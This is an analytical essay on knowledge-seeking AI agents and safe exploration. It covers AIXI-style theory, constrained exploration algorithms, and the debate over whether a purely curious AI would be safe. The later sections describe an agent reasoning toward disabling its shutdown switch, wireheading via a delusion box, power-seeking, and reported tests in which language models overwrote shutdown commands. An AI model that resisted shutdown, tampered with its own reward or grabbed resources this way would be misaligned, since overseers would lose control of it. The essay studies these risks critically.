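Theorists have studied how a curious agent would behave if it could reason perfectly. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and maximises expected reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, replaced that reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, which produces a *knowledge-seeking agent* that needs no teacher to define its tasks. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, gives another reason to study them. Knowledge is an objective quantity once one has chosen the possible environments and their initial probabilities, while a task reward is arbitrary.

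The early version seeks observations that it considers improbable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the value of a policy π for such an agent as

V_Ent(π) = E[ −log₂ ξ(observations) ]

where ξ is the agent's overall prediction, an average over all possible environments weighted by their current probabilities. This works if the environment is deterministic, but otherwise the agent has the noisy television problem.

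Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined an agent that seeks information gain:

V_IG(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν^π ‖ ξ^π)

Here w(ν) is the probability the agent currently gives to environment ν, and ν^π is the distribution of what it would observe there under policy π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from the average, ξ^π. The sum equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. A coin that is fair in every possible environment adds nothing to the sum, because ν^π and ξ^π are then the same. In the AIXIjs demonstration, agents of the early type got stuck at a square that produced random observations, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the rest of the grid.

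Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. In a trap with nothing new inside, the agent would lose everything it could have learned elsewhere, and this loss lowers the value of any policy that leads there. A trap that offered enough to learn, such as a locked room full of unfamiliar machinery, could still attract the agent.

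### A door that may be a trap

Suppose such an agent stands in front of a door that is a trap with probability 0.1. It will see whether the door is a trap before the trap ends all further observation. Opening the door therefore provides

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits.

A further F bits remain to be learned elsewhere. If the agent opens the door now, it loses them with probability 0.1, an expected loss of 0.1F. It therefore prefers leaving the door shut to opening it immediately if F is more than about 4.7. But it also has a third option, which is to open the door last:

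| Plan | Expected information | F = 3 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door first | 0.47 + 0.9F | 3.17 | 9.47 |
| Never open it | F | 3 | 10 |
| Learn everything else, then open it | F + 0.47 | 3.47 | 10.47 |

Without discounting, the third plan is best for any positive F. The agent leaves the door shut while there is more to learn elsewhere, and then opens it, because by then it has no other information to lose. This plan is still best if the trap destroys the agent before it can see anything. The door is then worth about 0.42 bits, because the agent removes its 0.47 bits of uncertainty only if it survives, which happens with probability 0.9.

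Discounting can make the agent take the dangerous action sooner. Suppose the rest of the world contains 100 bits, but the agent can collect only 0.1 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those 100 bits are worth 1 bit now. Opening the door first is worth 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.28 bits, so the agent opens it immediately, even though this risks everything it could learn later. With a discount factor of 0.99, it leaves the door until last.

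The ensembles in practical agents may not provide even this much protection. To avoid a trap for the right reason, an agent has to predict that it will learn nothing more inside. If an ensemble has no data from traps, its members are likely to disagree about what happens there, so every imagined step in the trap earns a reward, and the trap can have one of the highest predicted rewards in the building.

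The agent also protects only its own access to information. If the robot can learn how a glass cabinet shatters and then keep exploring, it loses nothing by breaking the cabinet, unless it could have learned more from the cabinet intact.

### Why some reward-seekers must try everything

Exploration can also destroy agents that seek reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that meet a standard called *strong asymptotic optimality*. In any computable environment, the difference between such an agent's expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position must go to zero over time. This standard does not penalise past mistakes. An agent in a trap meets it easily, because no policy could do better from there.

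The theorem rests on the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the true environment no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would require near-maximal reward for almost all of the future that the agent cares about. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated. An agent with no way to destroy itself would be unable to do very much, and they compare it to a person in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen.

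The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a certain number of times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying.
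3. Some courses of action have at least a small chance of destroying the agent. If the chance is 1% each time, the agent survives 100 attempts with a probability of about 37%, and 1,000 attempts with a probability of about 0.004%.

A weaker standard, which only requires the agent to do well on average over time, leads to a similar result. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

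AIXI is an exception because it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 forever, which has an initial probability of ½, or gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and receives nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent then gives up, so it may miss the higher reward but no longer takes the risk of exploring.

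The theorem does not apply directly to a pure knowledge-seeker. The theorem's second step relies on the environment supplying the reward, so that one more attempt could always lead to maximal reward forever, whereas a knowledge-seeker computes its reward from its own beliefs. If its initial uncertainty is finite, the total information it can expect to gain is also finite, and it can compare the shrinking value of another attempt with what it might lose. Orseau did prove a form of strong asymptotic optimality for the 2011 agent, but with respect to the agent's own goal. A knowledge-seeker may still destroy itself, because a single attempt can be enough, as in the door example.

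Cohen and colleagues discuss two hybrid agents, which seek reward most of the time and explore like a knowledge-seeker in between. They tested both in a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Both explored until they fell into traps. The hybrids look for information over limited periods, which would explain the apparent conflict with the 2013 result. One of them, Inq, introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), considers "expeditions" of various lengths, including a single step. On a one-step expedition, the door would be worth its full 0.47 bits, and the F bits at risk would not count. The agents in the test also planned only six steps ahead.

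### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, act in its place. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

If Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, it cannot keep expecting to gain much information, so the probability that it calls on the mentor goes to zero. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that its discounting does not keep lengthening its planning horizon. In the grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents in the test.

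Mentee explores safely, but it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. The approach also depends on the mentor's judgement. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who vetoes, because people may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions even if they can't recognise it as dangerous.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also relies on an advisor. Cohen and colleagues explain that its agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take that action there. This rule is stricter, but it works only when the number of states is finite.

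Neither method carries over easily to a purely curious agent. Mentee can stop relying on its mentor because it has a task reward to pursue when it isn't exploring. A purely curious agent only explores, so the mentor would have to choose every action.

### Limiting the expected cost

Another approach lets the agent choose its own exploration but limits the harm it may cause. The designers define a cost for each state and action, for example 1 for every collision, and a budget d. The agent then solves

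maximise the expected sum of σ, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

This differs from subtracting a penalty from the reward. If the penalty for a collision is 5 points, an uncertainty of 6 makes the collision worthwhile, whereas no amount of uncertainty justifies exceeding the budget. But the agent still ignores any harm that the designers left out of the cost function. This is a particular problem for a curious agent because it looks for situations nobody has seen before, for which designers are least likely to have defined a cost.

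An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee staying within the budget, since its first action might exceed it. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) therefore assumes that the agent starts with one policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin. Many engineering problems already have such a policy, for example the rules that currently operate a mobile phone network.

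Their algorithm, SWEET, covers environments with finitely many states, and also some larger ones with a simple structure. It computes a number U(π) for each policy π, which bounds how wrong the model could be about that policy's total cost or reward. U serves both as the measure of curiosity and as the safety margin:

1. The agent follows the known safe policy until its model of that policy is accurate enough.
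2. It then considers every policy for which estimated cost + U(π) is within the limit.
3. Among these, it follows the policy with the largest U(π), updates its model and repeats.
4. It stops when even the largest U is small.

Suppose the limit is 0.10, on a scale where the worst possible episode has a cost of 1. The agent may not try a policy with an estimated cost of 0.04 and a U of 0.08, since the policy's cost could be as high as 0.12. Once data from other policies have reduced U to 0.05, the agent may try it.

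With high probability, every policy the agent follows keeps its expected cost within the limit, and afterwards the agent can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward. The number of episodes needed scales with the numbers of states and actions at the same order as it would without a constraint. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. This factor is at least 100 with a limit of 0.10 and at least a million with a limit of 0.001. "Nearly no additional" therefore describes how the bound scales for a fixed limit, and a stricter limit can make the bound much larger.

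The guarantee also applies to expected cost, which allows for occasional disasters. Suppose the safe policy costs 0.05 and a reckless one always costs 1. An agent that is reckless in 5% of episodes and safe in the rest has an expected cost of 0.0975, just within the limit of 0.10. The proof uses such mixtures to show that the agent can learn about policies whose cost is too high to follow all the time. Occasional recklessness may be acceptable if the cost measures electricity use, but not if it measures a robot's collisions with people.

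*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) instead measures safety at each step. Whenever a state's safety cost exceeds a threshold, the excess counts as a violation, and steps below the threshold cannot offset it. Because the agent has to learn from noisy feedback which states exceed the threshold, the method aims to keep the total violation small during exploration, which is a weaker guarantee than avoiding violations altogether.

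### Expanding a set of safe policies

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, extends OPAX to continuous environments with a cost limit. In each episode it solves

maximise over π and f: E[ Σ ‖σ(s, a)‖ ], subject to max over f′ of cost(π, f′) ≤ d

where f and f′ range over all dynamics that are plausible given the data. Like OPAX, the agent is optimistic about what it can learn, but it is pessimistic about what it may damage. If the robot does not know how slippery a ramp is, it may use the ramp only if its cost would stay within the budget on the most slippery surface that the data allow.

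The set of permitted policies grows as the agent learns. If the limit on damage is 10, a policy that could cause between 2 and 14 is not permitted. If exploring nearby narrows that range to between 3 and 9, the policy becomes available, and the agent can use it to explore further. Curiosity is useful for safety here because reducing uncertainty makes more policies provably safe. An agent that pursued only the task reward might never collect the data it needs to expand its initial set of permitted policies.

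As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe stays within the budget in every episode. They also give an upper bound on the number of episodes it needs before it can find a near-optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The bound grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The proof requires smooth dynamics, a calibrated model and an initial set of safe policies. The agent may miss a better policy that it cannot reach through a series of safe ones.

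On the pendulum and the cart, where the agents used Gaussian processes, ActSafe never broke the safety limits. OPAX and a version of ActSafe without pessimism both did. ActSafe's safer exploration led to somewhat lower scores than theirs when the agents later used their models to swing the pendulum up.

The guarantee does not extend to the version that uses neural networks and learns from images. Because As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network, they allowed 200,000 steps of data collection without counting safety violations. In a real application, this stage would need supervision. Afterwards, ActSafe still violated the constraints, but much less than earlier methods. In three navigation tasks with sparse rewards, it broke the limit once and did much better than an agent that explored only for the task reward.

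### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check safety while the agent is acting. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At every step t, it adds up

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost

where the second term assumes that the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action with an estimated (discounted) remaining cost of 5 is acceptable, but one with 7 is not. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty, so σ has two opposite effects. It attracts the agent when it plans its exploration, and it makes the cautious policy take over sooner.

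If its model is calibrated and its cautious policy is safe, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. In simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those in training, it met the constraints throughout. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the limits and ended up with about twice the reward of its initial policy.

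SOOPER is a balanced agent rather than a purely curious one. Wendl and colleagues criticise the purely curious first phase of methods such as ActSafe because the agent uses time and computation on a policy unrelated to its task, and may perform arbitrarily badly during that phase. This objection is good only if the designers know the task, because otherwise there is no task performance to lose.

The race car, like ActSafe's pendulum, starts over in every episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning in a single run without resets as an open problem, along with guaranteeing that the agent will, with high probability, avoid particular states. Both matter for a robot that can lock itself in a storeroom. Unless the designers accounted for locked doors in the cost function, the robot's cost stays at zero while it is trapped, so it never exceeds its budget.

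## Would a capable agent that wants only knowledge be safe?

Designers can limit what a robot damages as long as they understand its situation at least as well as it does. A much more capable agent might find ways around their limits, so safety would depend more on what the agent wants. Some people argue that an agent that wanted only knowledge would be safe because it has no external reward to tamper with, its curiosity ends once it has learned the world, it would preserve humans because they are interesting, and it does not need power. The first reason is the strongest, and the other three hold only in forms too weak to protect people. Most arguments on both sides assume an *ideal optimiser*, an agent that nobody has built and that always finds the best plan for its objective.

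### No external reward to tamper with

An agent whose reward comes from outside can cheat by taking control of the reward's source. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world, neutralises everyone who could stop it, and gives itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. A purely curious agent computes its own reward, so it has no outside source to seize.

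The agent could still feed its sensors false input. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They compared four ideal agents modelled on AIXI:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
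|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | the reward in its observations | sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeker | observations that show its goal achieved | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | correct predictions | produces a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | ruling out possible worlds | avoids using it constantly |

The reinforcement learner starts to use the box, at the latest, when it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9.

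Suppose a knowledge-seeker could be in any of eight equally likely buildings. Each look down a corridor rules out half of the remaining buildings, so it knows where it is after three looks. If it programs the box to show a corridor instead, it will see the same picture whichever building it is in and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau offer informal arguments and few proofs, but this argument seems sound. They even suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI because it behaves as its designers intended, but that doesn't show that people would be safe around it.

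The delusion box changes what the agent observes. An agent might instead change its own uncertainty, for example by forgetting. Suppose it learns the same 3 bits of information ten times, deleting them each time before relearning them. If the designers reward only gains, the agent earns 30 bits of reward. If they also subtract the uncertainty that each deletion adds back, it earns only 3. Ensemble disagreement is never negative, so, like the first reward, it doesn't penalize forgetting. An agent that could edit its own training code could cheat even more easily, by enlarging the random starting weights of its models to raise their disagreement.

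Whether an agent would scramble its own ensemble to raise its uncertainty depends on how it evaluates plans. If it scores every plan with its current ensemble, it gains nothing by planning to scramble that ensemble, because the scrambled version isn't used for scoring. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard recommends a related safeguard, which is to define what an agent values in terms of its model of the world. Hibbard adds that the model must be accurate, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may come to harm without any self-deception. A model-free learner that receives its uncertainty as an ordinary number lacks this protection. If it happens to find a way to raise the number, training will reinforce whatever it did. The simulated walkers in today's curiosity experiments cannot access their own weights, so the problem concerns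 far more capable agents.

An agent could also manufacture things to be uncertain about. In 2009 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an AI the goal of finding ever better ways to compress its data, and expected such an AI to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that it might build devices that encrypt a monotonous signal with a random key and later reveal the key. The encrypted signal looks random until the agent sees the key, then compresses to almost nothing, so every device provides a large reward. An agent that seeks information gain could similarly have a machine seal random numbers in a million boxes, then open them. It would learn a true fact from each box, but the facts would be worthless to anyone else.

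### Whether curiosity ends

The agent Mentee calls on its mentor less and less because its initial uncertainty is finite, leaving only a finite amount to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use this fact to derive a numerical limit for an earlier agent with a mentor, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The probability p that the mentor takes over for an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain if the mentor does. Each episode therefore provides, on average, information at least proportional to p². Because the total information is finite, the sum of p² over all episodes must also be finite.

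This rules out a probability of 1/√i in episode i, because the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. A probability of 1/i is allowed. The mentor would then take over about 14 times in the first million episodes, and would always be needed occasionally.

If there is a finite amount to learn, that limits how many bits a purely curious agent can gain, but not how long it takes or how much damage it does in the process. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about as much as a phone can store. If one instrument provides one useful bit per second, collecting a trillion takes about 32,000 years. A million such instruments would need less than 12 days. An agent that discounts the future therefore has a strong reason to build more instruments, even though it will eventually run out of things to learn.

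The total may also be infinite. AIXI's usual prior gives each environment a weight that halves with every additional bit of complexity, and this prior has infinite entropy. BoMAI's designers have to assume a prior with finite entropy.

Once a purely curious agent has nothing left to learn, it is indifferent among all policies, so it has no reason to dismantle its instruments or return the land they stand on.

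### Keeping humans because they are interesting

The best-known proposal for a curious AI comes from Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported on the online discussion in which Musk described xAI's aim of understanding the universe. Musk argued that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

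Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with programmed values could flip to the opposite values. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games, and the idea behind it is that defining a good character also defines its opposite.

Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). On inversion, he pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler and that this had not produced the opposite behavior. That evidence looks weaker now, because Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a language model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. But Alexander also pointed out that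 curiosity could be inverted too, producing an AI that preferred dull moon rocks to cities, and that point still holds.

Alexander's main objection is that an AI that finds humans interesting won't necessarily treat them well. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and could let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might also learn with fewer resources by scanning people and running simulations.

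In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point in terms of resources. An AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, they argue, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. The following invented figures show how this differs from Musk's comparison. They give the information an agent could gain in a year from four uses of the same land and energy:

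| Use | Information per year |
|---|---|
| Bare rock | 1 |
| People living freely | 50 |
| Controlled experiments on people | 200 |
| New instruments and varied simulations | 1,000 |

Musk compares people with rock, and people win. An ideal optimiser would compare all four.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in a February 2026 interview, suggesting that humans are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources to make slightly more robots, and that the AI would lose all the information associated with humans. He also argued that many copies of one robot would add little, since variety matters as well as quantity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that an AI that valued variety could make its robots different from one another.

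Musk is right that people need only a small share of the resources available to an AI that has spread beyond Earth. This might protect them from an agent satisfied with learning a lot. But an ideal optimiser would still use that small share in whatever way taught it the most, and people would be safe only if that meant leaving them as they are.

A patient agent would leave destructive experiments until last, as it does with a suspected trap. If it can learn 20 bits by watching a town and 5 bits from an experiment that destroys the town, it learns 25 bits by watching first but only 5 by starting with the experiment. It would therefore delay the experiment until it had learned what it could by watching, then destroy the town to learn the remaining 5 bits.

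People may never stop doing new things, in which case the agent would have no natural point at which to stop watching them. This seems to be the best argument for Musk's side. But the agent would still have no reason to give people comfortable lives, since it would choose whichever conditions taught it most, which might include wars and famines. Its interest may also fade. Schmidhuber argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that data are interesting only temporarily, while an observer is learning to compress them better. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built a colony of happy rats, saw what happened, and went back to other experiments.

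It is also unclear whether a formal measure would rank people highly. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, warns that some things are interesting under Schmidhuber's definition but not to humans. The encryption devices are an example.

Musk also compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have chosen to protect in reserves. But people protect chimpanzees for several reasons, including curiosity, sympathy and a belief that extinction is wrong, and a purely curious agent would have only curiosity. Patel pointed out that humans have not tried to expand the range of chimpanzees, whereas Musk hopes that AI will help human civilisation to grow.

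### Instruments, energy and shutdown

Learning a fact does not take it away from anyone else, but the telescopes, laboratories and computers used to learn it need materials and energy that people may want for something else. Learning also takes time, so an agent that has more to learn has a reason to keep running. Musk acknowledged this in the interview with Patel, saying that to understand the universe, "you have to be curious and you have to exist."

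The general form of this argument is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a formal version by Turner and colleagues. In their definition, a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well, on average, under many different possible rewards. Their theorem is that in many environments, an agent that acts optimally for a reward picked at random will tend to head for such states.

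Several philosophers think the thesis is overstated. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that it contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards particular choices and do not guarantee them.

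These objections carry less weight here because the goal is known. *The Veto Variable* gives a simpler argument that doesn't require averaging over random goals. If an agent must keep running for some time to achieve its goal, shutting it down earlier means it achieves less of that goal. Tarsney also finds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a very capable knowledge-seeker could be one of them.

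*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different objection that does apply. It challenges the inference that an agent will pursue power because power would help it achieve its goals. An ideal optimiser would do so by definition, but a trained system may fail to see the opportunity or have habits that stop it.

How strongly a knowledge-seeker would resist shutdown depends on how far ahead it looks and how much it has left to learn. Suppose it learns one bit a day and its operators plan to switch it off after 10 days. It could instead try to disable the switch today. If the attempt fails, the operators shut it down at once. The agent tries if its chance of success is above the threshold in the last column:

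| Bits left to learn | Discount factor per day | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 1 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

An agent that has a lot to learn and does not discount the future therefore resists even when it will probably fail. A short-sighted agent almost never resists, because it gives little weight to anything after the tenth day. But short-sightedness also makes a knowledge-seeking agent more willing to open a dangerous door early, so steep discounting alone cannot make it safe.

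Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about survival. In the second half of their paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it can take the maximum reward from the delusion box for as long as it stays intact. The knowledge-seeker cannot become a pure survival agent, since staying intact alone teaches it nothing. But it must prevent changes that would stop it from choosing its actions intelligently, including changes its operators might want to make.

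BoMAI avoids the incentive to gain power by restricting the agent's situation. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and each episode ends when the operator leaves. It cares only about reward in the current episode and cannot affect the outside world until that episode ends, so power outside the room is useless to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that the agent would be indifferent to such power in the long run, though their proof needs an assumption about how the agent models the world, and no computer could run the algorithm.

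An operator could confine a knowledge-seeker in the same way and reward it only for what it learns in the current episode. It would then have no reason to build telescopes, protect its future operation or otherwise seek power. But it could learn about the outside world only from what the operator typed in, so it would lose most of what makes a curious agent useful.

### What present systems show

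Before a curious AI could be either safe or dangerous in these ways, someone would have to build one, and Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts in ways that look curious. It uncovers ruined cities and sends probes to distant moons. It may have learned to value curiosity, but several other goals would have produced the same behaviour:

- If it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, an empty solar system would suit it best.
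- If it is curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because new people complicate the picture.
- If it values complexity in the technical sense, it might replace people with random noise.

The purely curious agents in simulators avoid some of this ambiguity because their designers write the reward as a formula. The formula may still be a poor measure of knowledge, as the noisy televisions showed.

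xAI's language model, Grok, illustrates the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that when xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that an instruction to seek the truth does not reliably produce a truth-seeking system. It says little about how a system that really wanted knowledge would behave. Patel raised a separate doubt about whether truth-seeking would be enough, since physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were rigorous about physics while serving those regimes.

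Musk has kept the argument but no longer expects humans to stay in control of a vastly more intelligent AI. In the 2026 interview, he called the outcomes he hopes for "only probabilities" and named tools for tracing a model's errors as the technical approach. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". An AI that has to be helpful has a task, so it would not be purely curious.

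xAI's practical safety measures do not depend on Musk's argument. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), staff evaluate models for specific behaviours, such as deceiving users, and for capabilities that criminals could misuse. It is unclear how well xAI carries this out. Mowshowitz writes that its former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by saying safety is everyone's job.

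Some language models have interfered with shutdown, though they are neither ideal optimisers nor curious agents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models were asked to shut down partway through a series of mathematics problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. The test did not measure any desire to learn, but it shows that developers cannot count on a system to accept shutdown just because nobody gave it a reason to resist.

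### Separating understanding from action

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes obtaining knowledge from a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part, a world model, would generate theories that could explain the available data. The other would answer questions by weighing those theories, so its answers would be uncertain when the theories conflict. A purely curious agent would use such a conflict to decide where to go next, while Scientist AI would only report it. Its designers would not give it any goals in the world, so switching it off would not keep it from achieving one.

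Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and the chance of harm is 0.1% under one and 20% under the other. The average is about 10%, so a limit of 1% would block the action even though the chance under the first theory is below the limit.

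A system that never acts depends on the data people collect. This can be a serious handicap, since random examples taught Cohn's simulated arm far less than chosen ones did. Scientist AI could help by estimating how much each possible experiment would reveal, and people could then decide which to run. But if they always ran the experiment with the highest estimate, they and the system would together behave like a purely curious agent. Separating understanding from acting makes people safer only if someone is willing to turn down an informative experiment.

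A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. The goal would then come from the user, so access to the system would need controls even if the system had no goals of its own.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose that when a system forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers stay calm and 5% of such banks fail. When it forecasts a 90% chance, customers withdraw their money and 90% fail. Both forecasts are accurate, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the harmless one. Designers could ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but they would need data from cases in which nobody did.

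The hardest objection to a curious AI, raised by Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares, is that developers cannot reliably choose what a trained system will want. A system trained only to answer questions might still develop goals of its own. Scientist AI has an advantage here because its designers can check its answers against data it has not seen, without letting it act. Such checks would be less informative about a system capable enough to recognise when it was being tested.
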